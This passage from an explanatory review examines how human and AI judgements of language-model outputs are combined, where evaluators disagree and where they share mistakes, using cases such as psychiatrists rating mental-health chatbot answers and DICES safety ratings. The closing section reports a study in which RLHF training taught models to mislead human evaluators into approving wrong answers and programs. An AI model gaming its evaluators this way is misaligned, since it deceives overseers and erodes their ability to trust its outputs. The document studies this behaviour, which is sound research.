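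One of the real datasets, MT-Bench, has a lot of disagreement. It contains people's preferences between answers from six language models from 2023 or earlier. STABLEVAL gave every model a score between 3.5 and 14.4 points higher than majority vote did, but STABLEVAL, Dawid–Skene and majority vote all ranked the models in the same order. When Bonagiri and colleagues drew random subsets of evaluators, a model's rank typically varied by 0.20 places under STABLEVAL, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.26 under majority vote.

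That gain is modest, and MT-Bench is an awkward test of it. To get a label for each answer, Bonagiri and colleagues counted a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. An answer can lose to a strong rival and beat a weak one, so two people who agree about its quality can give it opposite labels. The researchers tried five other conversions, and only the top two models ever changed places. But those conversions only changed how ties counted, so the label still depended on the opponent.

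Two other datasets had only two systems to rank, and all three methods were perfectly stable on them. In the fourth dataset, two experts rated 39 medical summaries by six systems. STABLEVAL was the least stable method on this dataset, and it changed the rank of five systems. Each system had only four to eight summaries, so none of the rankings is very reliable.

### Whose idea of quality?

The hidden label in these models is whatever best explains the verdicts, which may not be the quality the reader has in mind. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the label can change when the evidence changes.

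BayesJudge combines verdicts from people and AI judges on pairs of answers. It gives each person an error table, as in Dawid–Skene. AI judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each one judges every pair in both orders. If θ is the strength of the preference for answer A over answer B and β is the judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first, the log-odds that the judge picks A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when A comes second. The sum of the two is 4θ and their difference is 4β, so preference and bias can be estimated separately. With only one order, a preference for A could not be told apart from a preference for the first answer.

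Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result about ties. When evaluators must choose a winner, a 60–40 split is compatible with no ties or with ties on almost every item. We can learn how common ties are only if evaluators are allowed to report them.

They tested the method on pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a 2021 dataset, with verdicts from three experts, five crowdworkers and the AI judge GPT-4o-mini. They withheld each person's verdicts on the test items in turn, and the method predicted those verdicts from everyone else's. There were three possible verdicts, including a tie.

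| Evidence used | Accuracy in predicting experts | Accuracy in predicting crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People and AI judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |

When all the evaluators are people, crowdworkers outnumber experts, so the hidden label is close to what crowdworkers prefer. Adding the AI judge moves the label towards what experts prefer, and the label is then little help in predicting how a crowdworker will vote. No method in the study was best at predicting both groups.

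The AI judge has so much influence partly because BayesJudge gives every person a full error table but allows the AI judge only a position bias. If the judge has some other fault, such as a taste for long summaries, the model treats it as evidence of quality. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out influences such as length. The reported 65.3% accuracy for experts therefore reflects the AI judge's closer agreement with the experts than with the crowd, rather than a neutral truth between the two groups.

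### Different explanations for the same verdicts

Dawid–Skene and similar models estimate each evaluator's reliability from how evaluators agree with one another, so they can rate an accurate minority as unreliable. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain a convincing false citation. Four of five evaluators approve these answers, while the fifth looks up the citations and rejects them. All five judge the remaining answers correctly. Dawid–Skene would estimate the four to be 100% accurate and the fifth 80% accurate, when in fact the four are 80% accurate and the fifth is 100% accurate. Adding more evaluators who don't check citations would strengthen the wrong conclusion. A dissenter may also be applying a different standard on principle, which the model would count as an error.

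The 20-answer illustration has a similar problem, because two explanations fit its table of verdicts exactly. In the first, which gives the final estimates, A is right 95% of the time and B and C 72%. In the second, B is always right, A is right on 14 answers and C on 12, and A and C are both wrong on four, compared with the 2.4 expected by chance. The verdicts themselves don't favour the first explanation. The model produces it because the second would violate the assumption of independence.

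Correlated errors can also make all the evaluators look more accurate than they are. In the earlier illustration, three evaluators who were each right 80% of the time shared one judgement on 30% of answers. If half the answers are good, Dawid–Skene would fit their verdicts perfectly by assuming independent evaluators who are each right 87% of the time. After three approvals, it would put the odds that an answer is good at about 310 to 1, when the correct odds are 9 to 1. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which applies this kind of model to laboratory tests, warns that positively correlated errors would inflate the estimates of accuracy.

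The fit can't reveal the problem because it uses up all the data, leaving none to check the assumptions. Three evaluators can produce eight patterns of pass and fail, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data contain seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (s and f for each evaluator and the share of good answers). Even then, swapping the labels "good" and "bad" gives an equally good fit, which can be ruled out only by assuming that most evaluators are better than chance.

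With two evaluators and two levels of quality, the ratings provide only three independent numbers for estimating five unknowns. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* had this problem with two tests on 93 wound samples, and its estimates depended on the starting guess. STABLEVAL's medical data have two evaluators and three levels of quality, which gives eight numbers for 14 unknowns. The imaginary observations that Bonagiri and colleagues add must therefore determine part of the result.

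With more evaluators, researchers can add correlations between their errors to the model and check whether it fits better, but this often doesn't show which model is right. In 2004 the biostatisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd studied diagnostic tests whose errors might be correlated in different ways. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for schistosomiasis tests, reports that the estimates of accuracy and of how common the disease was differed substantially between models of the correlation. With ten or fewer tests, it was typically very difficult to tell statistically which model was right, and few AI evaluations have more than ten people judging each output.

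Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, counts the possibilities that evaluators' responses rule out. A yes-or-no test with 1,000 questions has 167,668,501 possible combinations of three numbers: how many questions have "yes" as the correct answer, how many of those an evaluator gets right, and how many of the "no" questions the evaluator gets right. Seeing the evaluator's responses cuts this to about 250,000. Responses from more evaluators narrow the possibilities further, but without an answer key, logic can show only that a proposed set of accuracies is consistent with the responses, not that it is true.

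### What a few trusted labels add

The answer key can be small. In the 20-answer illustration, A and B disagree on six answers. A is right on about five of them under the first explanation and on none under the second, so an expert who checked those six could almost certainly tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels from earlier evaluations. Organisations often test each new version of an AI system with many of the same evaluators, and have experts check a random sample of the outputs. HERO estimates s and f for each evaluator by running Dawid–Skene on the old data, with the true label fixed wherever an expert has supplied one. In a new evaluation without expert labels, it keeps those error rates and finds the share of good outputs that makes the new verdicts most probable. With one evaluator, this is Rogan and Gladen's correction.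 Because HERO estimates the new system's own quality, it does not pull every system's estimate towards a common average.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the estimated error rates converge to the true ones if evaluators err independently given the expert's label and their error rates stay the same from one evaluation to the next. They also show that the same procedure may fail to find the true rates without the expert labels.

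One test of the method used a technology company's data on defects in 3D objects made by AI systems. Experts had labelled 10% of the outputs. The seven ordinary evaluators' agreement with the experts ranged from under 40% to over 80%, and the mix of evaluators changed between rounds. The defect rate was 24% by the experts' standard.

| Method | Average estimate of the defect rate | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) |
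|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0% | 1.9 points |
| Dawid–Skene without trusted labels | 12.0% | 2.7 points |
| Error rates from the trusted labels alone | 6.9% | 12.1 points |
| HERO, error rates only | 30.2% | 7.0 points |
| HERO with a further adjustment | 28.8% | 6.4 points |

Majority vote gave the most stable estimate, but it was less than half the true rate. Dawid–Skene barely improved on it. HERO came closer but varied more from sample to sample and overestimated the rate. Calculating error rates only on the outputs that experts had labelled gave the worst results, because there were too few of these outputs per evaluator. The experts' labels were useful when combined with the much larger number of outputs that experts had not seen.

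The further adjustment compares the new sample with the old data. In this test, it used defect labels predicted by GPT-5. If the new sample has more predicted defects than the historical average, HERO lowers its estimate, on the assumption that the excess is due to chance. This assumption is reasonable for features of the prompts, which may stay the same between rounds, but risky for predictions about the outputs. A new system with fewer real defects would also have fewer predicted ones, so the adjustment would push its estimated defect rate back up towards the old system's. Ruan and colleagues say the method requires the distributions in the two periods to be comparable.

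HERO also can't correct the experts' mistakes, because it estimates what they would have said. The organisation still has to choose between the experts and the crowdworkers in the SummEval data, but it does so openly when it decides whose labels to trust, instead of leaving the choice to whichever group is larger.

### More outputs or more evaluators?

Anyone who pays for ratings has to decide whether to collect one verdict on each of 1,000 outputs or, say, ten verdicts on each of 100. For a simple average score, the usual formula favours more outputs. If N is the number of outputs and K the number of evaluators per output, then

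variance of the average = (variance between outputs)/N + (variance between evaluators)/(N × K)

With a fixed budget of N × K ratings, the first term is smallest when each output gets one evaluator, and the second stays the same however we divide the ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found in practice that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

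Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a different conclusion for tasks on which people's opinions differ. In *Forest vs Tree*, they fitted simulations to real ratings of subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot replies. As in the DICES experiment described earlier, they looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably separate a model that matched the raters from a worse one. The simulations covered between 100 and 50,000 items and between one and 500 raters per item (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*).

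For every dataset, at least one measure of performance needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. The design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item, well above the usual three to five.

Three to five raters can be too few. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, two separate panels of three would reach different majority verdicts on it 46% of the time, and two panels of five would do so 43% of the time. A team that repeated the evaluation with new raters would therefore compare its models against noticeably different "correct" labels. Small panels also give a poor estimate of how divided people are. The share of three raters who call the comment toxic has a standard error of 28 percentage points, compared with 8 points for 40 raters.

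How much this matters depends on the measure. Korn and Welty recommend more items with fewer raters each for matching the majority verdict, and more raters per item for matching the whole range of opinion. A single rating can't show a range of opinion. On comments like the one above, a model whose responses followed the public's 60–40 split perfectly would still differ from a lone rater 48% of the time.

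The later study by Pandita and colleagues, which included the DICES experiment, suggests that the dataset matters as much as the measure. The table shows the smallest budget at which the two models could be told apart when 30% of the worse model's responses were random, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the distribution of labels |
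|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| D3code (offensive text) | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

The distribution measure is the average difference between the model's and the panel's shares of each label. For matching the majority label, one rater per item was best on the Toxicity data, as Korn and Welty's advice implies, but D3code needed 100 raters per item. When the models differed less, with 20% of responses random, no budget up to 50,000 ratings could separate them by majority label on DICES, while 2,500 ratings were enough with the distribution measure.

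The DICES and Toxicity figures account for the same people rating many items, which makes extra raters more valuable. When the researchers ignored this overlap on DICES, 40 raters per item looked best for the distribution measure instead of 100. On the Toxicity data, where the same small group rates a whole batch of comments, ignoring the overlap made 500 ratings seem enough for matching the majority label, but the more realistic simulation needed 2,500.

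These results favour large panels partly because of how the researchers made one model worse. They spread random responses evenly across the items, so every item contained some evidence of the difference, but real systems often fail on particular kinds of request. With 100 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. If a system fails badly in one conversation in twenty, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will include a failure.

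## Psychiatrists who disagree about the same chatbot answers

A large panel can show how divided people are, but a company checking whether its chatbot is safe for suicidal users will usually ask a few specialists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such specialists agree. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary people in distress, covering ten risks, such as an answer that supports suicidal thoughts or reinforces hallucinations. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

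Three psychiatrists, whom the paper calls A, B and C, attended a 90-minute session on applying the rubric. They then independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, and the researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

| Criterion | ICC for one psychiatrist | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
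| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The researchers used guidelines that class an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and all eight ICCs are below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is fair at best.

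Jafari and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.269 for all the ratings together, which they interpret as 27% of the variance reflecting real differences between answers. That share is probably too high, because the eight separate ICCs average 0.21 and pooling the criteria adds differences between the criteria themselves. For example, all three psychiatrists gave higher scores for harm than for boundaries.

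The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement would not help. Their own tables suggest a more mixed explanation.

### Strictness or substance?

Two psychiatrists can give different scores because one is stricter, or because they disagree about which answers are better. An analyst can remove a constant difference in strictness by subtracting each psychiatrist's average score from their individual scores, but this doesn't remove disagreements about which answers are better.

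A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. Suppose one psychiatrist gives four answers 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 2, 2 and 3. They agree completely about which answer is best, yet alpha, computed with squared differences, is −0.47. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries may reflect the second kind of disagreement, as Jafari and colleagues say ("When one rater scored high, others systematically scored low"), but it could also come from differences in strictness.

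The ICC in the table also counts strictness as disagreement, because it measures absolute agreement:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from strictness + everything else)

"Everything else" includes both disagreement about which answers are better and inconsistency. The paper doesn't report an ICC for consistency, which would leave out the strictness term, but we can estimate it for boundaries. The three average scores (3.82, 3.54 and 2.13) have a variance of 0.82, which is the strictness term. The other two terms together equal the average variance of each psychiatrist's own scores, and the paper's description of those scores implies that this average is at least 0.32.

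If the variance left after removing differences in the psychiatrists' strictness is 0.32, the total variance is 1.14. Multiplying that total by the reported ICC of 0.087 gives a variance between answers of about 0.10. Strictness then accounts for 72% of the total, and removing it raises the ICC to 0.10/0.32, or 0.31. If psychiatrist B's scores varied more than the minimum assumed here, the ICC without strictness would be lower, perhaps 0.2.

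For active listening, the psychiatrists' averages were close together, and the same calculation raises the ICC from 0.295 to at most 0.37. Differences in strictness therefore explain most of the gap between the worst criterion and the best one, but not why agreement is poor on both.

Some of the remaining disagreement on boundaries may come from one psychiatrist's narrow use of the scale. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Someone who gives nearly every answer the same score hardly ranks them, which lowers the panel's reliability even if the others agree. Suppose two psychiatrists spread their scores equally widely, with a correlation of 0.6, and a third gives everything a 2. Once differences in strictness are removed, the ICC for the three is 0.30, about the same as the actual panel's on boundaries after the same adjustment. A and B may therefore have agreed fairly well with each other.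 The researchers have published the ratings, so anyone could check.

C's harm scores also varied little. An average of 4.78 out of 5 is possible only if at least 78% of the scores were 5s. When most answers are close to harmless, low variance between answers also lowers the ICC, just as kappa falls when nearly every output is good.

On relevance, actionability and active listening, C's averages leave more room for variation, and differences in strictness matter less. Much of the low reliability must come from psychiatrists having different opinions about which answers are better or scoring inconsistently. We can't tell how much each contributes, because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once. If they had scored 40 of the answers again a month later, we would know how often each psychiatrist's scores changed.

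We can subtract differences in strictness to find out which of the four models is best, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to release, because the dispute is then about where the pass mark should be. With a pass mark of 3 for boundaries, A would pass nearly every answer and C would fail at least 92% of them.

### Does a chatbot have to say what it is?

In the interview, C explained the low scores for boundaries. C gave a high score only when an answer included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. C thought the reminder was essential because a chatbot has no way to determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if an answer wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help.

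Jafari and colleagues present this as a conflict of values that no rubric could resolve, but their rubric made the disagreement worse. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C apparently scored such answers based on the missing disclaimer, and A based on the referral.

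*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement about safety. Evaluators may misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for better training and quality control. The instructions may be ambiguous and need rewriting. Or evaluators may hold different values, and somebody has to decide how to accommodate them. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying an instruction can mean choosing between values.

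For example, researchers could replace the boundaries criterion with two yes-or-no questions about whether the answer says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on nearly all of these judgments. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but this would be one disagreement rather than hundreds of conflicting scores.

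The interviews also suggest broader differences. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether an answer would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasised culture and the user's circumstances. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't tell whether the scores reflect a clinical philosophy or a personal habit. Testing this would require several psychiatrists for each outlook, who declare it in advance, to see whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest.

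Some of B's scores look more like a general impression than eight separate judgements. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. The researchers take this as a sign that the three think about the criteria differently. C's correlation could also be low because C gave almost every answer the same score for boundaries.

### What the figures say about harm and suicide

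Of the three psychiatrists, C rated the answers least harmful and B rated them most harmful, according to the rubric. The paper describes C as the one who saw the most harm, because C's harm scores were the highest, but higher scores on the rubric mean less harm. On severity, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. On likelihood, 1 means that a user is almost certain to act on harmful content and 5 means that there is no harmful content. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions on screen as they scored.

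C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm. This contradicts Jafari and colleagues' claim that C consistently judged the answers both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did, and it undermines one of the paper's arguments for principled disagreement. C may have had good reasons for that combination, since an answer can be impersonal without being dangerous. But correcting for strictness requires a separate correction for each criterion, because a single correction for C would make the harm scores less comparable.

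The psychiatrists disagreed about as much over hallucinations and delusions as over suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so the claim that suicide and self-harm divided them most also needs qualifying. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. It was 0.602 for answers that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. Each category has only 36 answers, so the difference between the first two is too small to rank them. Disagreement was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461.

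The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.256. However, ten categories make 45 possible pairs, and a comparison between a category near the top and the one at the bottom is more likely to look significant by chance. Better support for the claim comes from the ten most disputed answers, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm. It seems fair to say that answers about suicide, self-harm and psychosis were more disputed than the rest, but not to single out suicide.

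### Should the disagreement be preserved?

Jafari and colleagues argue against averaging such scores. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still somewhat too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the answer. A company that trains a model on the average may not realise it is choosing a standard that nobody on the panel holds.

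They also doubt that discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already calibrated together, and as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." To agree, one of them would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

Instead, they recommend that developers report reliability for each criterion, ask experts to state their clinical outlook before they begin, and keep scores from different outlooks separate. Answers that experts disagree about should prompt more cautious behaviour or human review. A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose.

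Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue more generally, in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, that majority votes remove minority opinions and averages dilute them, even though the minority may know the most about the matter. They limit the argument to "relevant" disagreement, so someone still has to show that a dissenting score reflects knowledge or considered judgement rather than a mistake.

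The psychiatrist study used only three evaluators, all trained in the United States, and the researchers accept that three such people can't represent their profession. They describe the result as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They have since polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). The poll was informal, but it makes it less likely that the original three were unusual.

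Jafari told Stanford HAI that averaging the scores of 1,000 experts who disagree would get no closer to the truth than averaging the scores of three. Jafari is right about the average, but a larger panel would still show whether one psychiatrist in three or one in fifty applies C's standard.

The psychiatrists also judged single answers to people they knew almost nothing about. B pointed out that each of them had to imagine the user: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Researchers could reduce disagreements that come from this missing information by describing the user's age, history and support, though a general-purpose chatbot often lacks these details too.

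Other disagreements rest on testable predictions, even though no blood test can settle them. B fears that cold answers drive people away, and a trial could check this by comparing how many people seek help after each style of answer. The trial would be slow, and with suicidal users it would raise serious ethical problems.

Finally, a deployed chatbot either tells a suicidal user that it is an AI or it doesn't, and keeping three separate sets of scores doesn't settle which it should do. At most, the people responsible can use the scores to see what they are choosing between.

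Developers may sometimes be able to avoid choosing between the psychiatrists' standards by looking for answers that all three find acceptable, rather than those with the highest average rating. For example, a brief reminder that the user is talking to an AI would meet C's standard, and nothing A said suggests that A would object. This approach will fail where the standards conflict, for example if the reminder makes an answer too cold for B.

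### When clinicians settle the standard first

Another 2026 study found much higher agreement on a similar subject. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues collected answers from four AI models to 16 messages based on published descriptions of patients with psychosis. Two people judged each of the 64 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it validated the user's delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Each person made 448 judgements, and the agreement between them had a kappa of 0.80. Where they differed, they reviewed the case together and agreed on a verdict.

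The raters had no clinical training. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the criteria, and the researchers had tested them on three other messages and rewritten the criteria that produced poor agreement. The raters therefore only had to recognise whether an answer contained certain things, not decide what good care is.

The figure of 0.80 isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs, and pooling the seven criteria may inflate it. Two raters who answer at random, each saying "yes" 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another, would agree on 82% of the answers. When the two criteria are pooled, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, even though both raters answered at random.

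Agreement between AI judges and the human consensus varied greatly by criterion. Reese and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three AI judges had a kappa with the consensus of 0.97 on whether the answer fails to refer the user to a professional, but only 0.34 on whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion. The researchers suggest that the second criterion is more abstract. A yes-or-no format evidently doesn't ensure agreement if evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts as "embellishing".

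Specific criteria also shift disagreement from scoring the answers to choosing the criteria. Reese and colleagues count any practical advice beyond a referral against an answer, because nobody has shown that AI models can advise people with psychosis safely. In the psychiatrist study, a tailored, step-by-step plan earns the highest score for actionability. Clarifying questions also raise an answer's score for active listening in that study, while Reese and colleagues treat questions about the user's delusion as unsafe. The raters within each panel could therefore agree perfectly while the two panels reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

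Both positions may be right for different patients, since only two of the ten risks in the psychiatrist study involve psychosis. But the choice between sets of criteria depends on the clinical evidence and the judgement of the clinicians who wrote them, not on a high kappa.

### Larger panels and differences between groups

DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations used in the experiments on panel size, is an earlier and much larger case. In these conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In the smaller part of the dataset, 123 American raters answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them for poor work, such as going suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In the larger part, 60 to 70 people from India and the United States rated each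 of 990 conversations.

A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to at least one question. The 104 remaining raters in the smaller part gave about 60% "safe" verdicts, 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An in-house safety expert also labelled each of these conversations, and five others checked the labels. The expert label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority verdict was "safe", and on 4% it was the other way round.

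Such a lopsided result suggests a difference in strictness, but the aggregation rule contributes to it. Under majority vote, a conversation that 40 of 104 people call unsafe counts as safe. If Aroyo and colleagues had flagged every conversation that at least a third of raters called unsafe, the crowd would have looked stricter from the same ratings.

The researchers recruited people from different ethnic groups, ages and genders to see whether safety ratings varied between them, and found that some characteristics mattered more than others. Latine raters agreed with each other most by inter-rater reliability, but white raters did by the share who chose the most popular verdict. With only 13 to 25 people in each ethnic group, a few unusual raters could affect these comparisons. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings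 or badly designed questions.

Later studies also found group differences, but mostly small ones. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) examined ratings of AI-generated images. A random rating from a woman had a 0.55 probability of being more severe than a random rating from a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Reliability within demographic groups averaged only 0.25, so people of the same age, gender or ethnicity still disagreed a great deal.

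*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets, including the larger part of DICES. Its statistical model includes a constant tendency for each rater to score high or low, which is what strictness means here. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 5% of the variation in strictness on average. Considered separately, the raters' cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, also explained about 5%. Most of the variation in strictness is therefore between individuals, and a rater's background predicts it poorly.

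A small average effect can still matter for particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that for roughly 10% of items, a panel chosen without regard to culture would label the item safe even though people with one of four broad sets of cultural values would find it unsafe. Subtracting each rater's average would not reveal these items, because the disagreement is about the items themselves.

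Shared guidelines seem to produce more agreement than a shared background does. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes another set of ratings of AI-generated images, in which an average of 4.09 out of five experts gave an image the same score. The researchers use the experts' ratings as the reference for what the guidelines require. As with the psychosis criteria, the experts may agree because they apply the same rules, which people outside the panel may reject.

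Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES ratings to try to recover the rules that individual raters follow. They marked which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model for each rater that predicts "unsafe" from those concepts. If two raters' models give different weight to the same concept, researchers know where to look for a misunderstanding, an unclear instruction or a difference in values. The models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy. The models can show that one rater reacts to mentions of drugs and another doesn't, but researchers still have to ask the raters or reread the instructions to find out why.

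## Mistakes that evaluators share

Ratings show when raters react differently to the same answer, but not when they all make the same mistake. Experiments with people have identified some causes of shared mistakes, though the most detailed measurements of how much such mistakes weaken a panel come from AI judges.

### Confident answers hide factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people notice. They gave AI models from 2023 hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language. With and without these instructions, the models produced 1,500 answers in total, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves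 to estimate the true error rates.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports these rates of factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
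| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. If all their marks were correct, the crowdworkers missed about 43% of the faulty cautious answers, 79% of the faulty ordinary ones and 91% of the faulty assertive ones. Complex language had little effect on what they marked.

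These shares are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The 24.6% represents about 14 answers, and chance could explain the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%. Majority voting may also have hidden some errors that individuals noticed. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict of four raters and counted a tie as half an error. If they did the same here, raters who each independently noticed 30% of errors would produce a recorded rate of 22%, close to the 21% for ordinary answers. Majority voting could therefore make an existing effect of tone look larger, but it wouldn't create one.

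An agreement coefficient would not have exposed the problem. In the earlier part of the study, raters' AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. Two people who each marked a random 16% of answers as containing an error would also score about 0.64, because they would usually agree that an answer had no error.

Raters' general impression of an answer seems to affect how they judge its facts. They marked more factual errors when the researchers showed an answer beside the wrong question, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. Answers that sounded more assertive also scored higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The table suggests that tone has its own effect on these scores, though better answers may simply sound more assertive.

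Evaluators who trust an assertive tone are relying on a very weak signal of whether a model has good grounds for what it says. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models of that period and found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an explanation sounded and the model's internal certainty, which is itself not the same as accuracy.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people still judge this way. Participants evaluated several chatbots over three rounds of tasks, and they often confused correctness with other criteria, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-written answers as credible.

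### Training a system on people's approval

Developers often train AI models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of confident wrong answers, this training can reward the AI model for giving them.

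*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

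The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare AI answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

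| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's outputs as the original's. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

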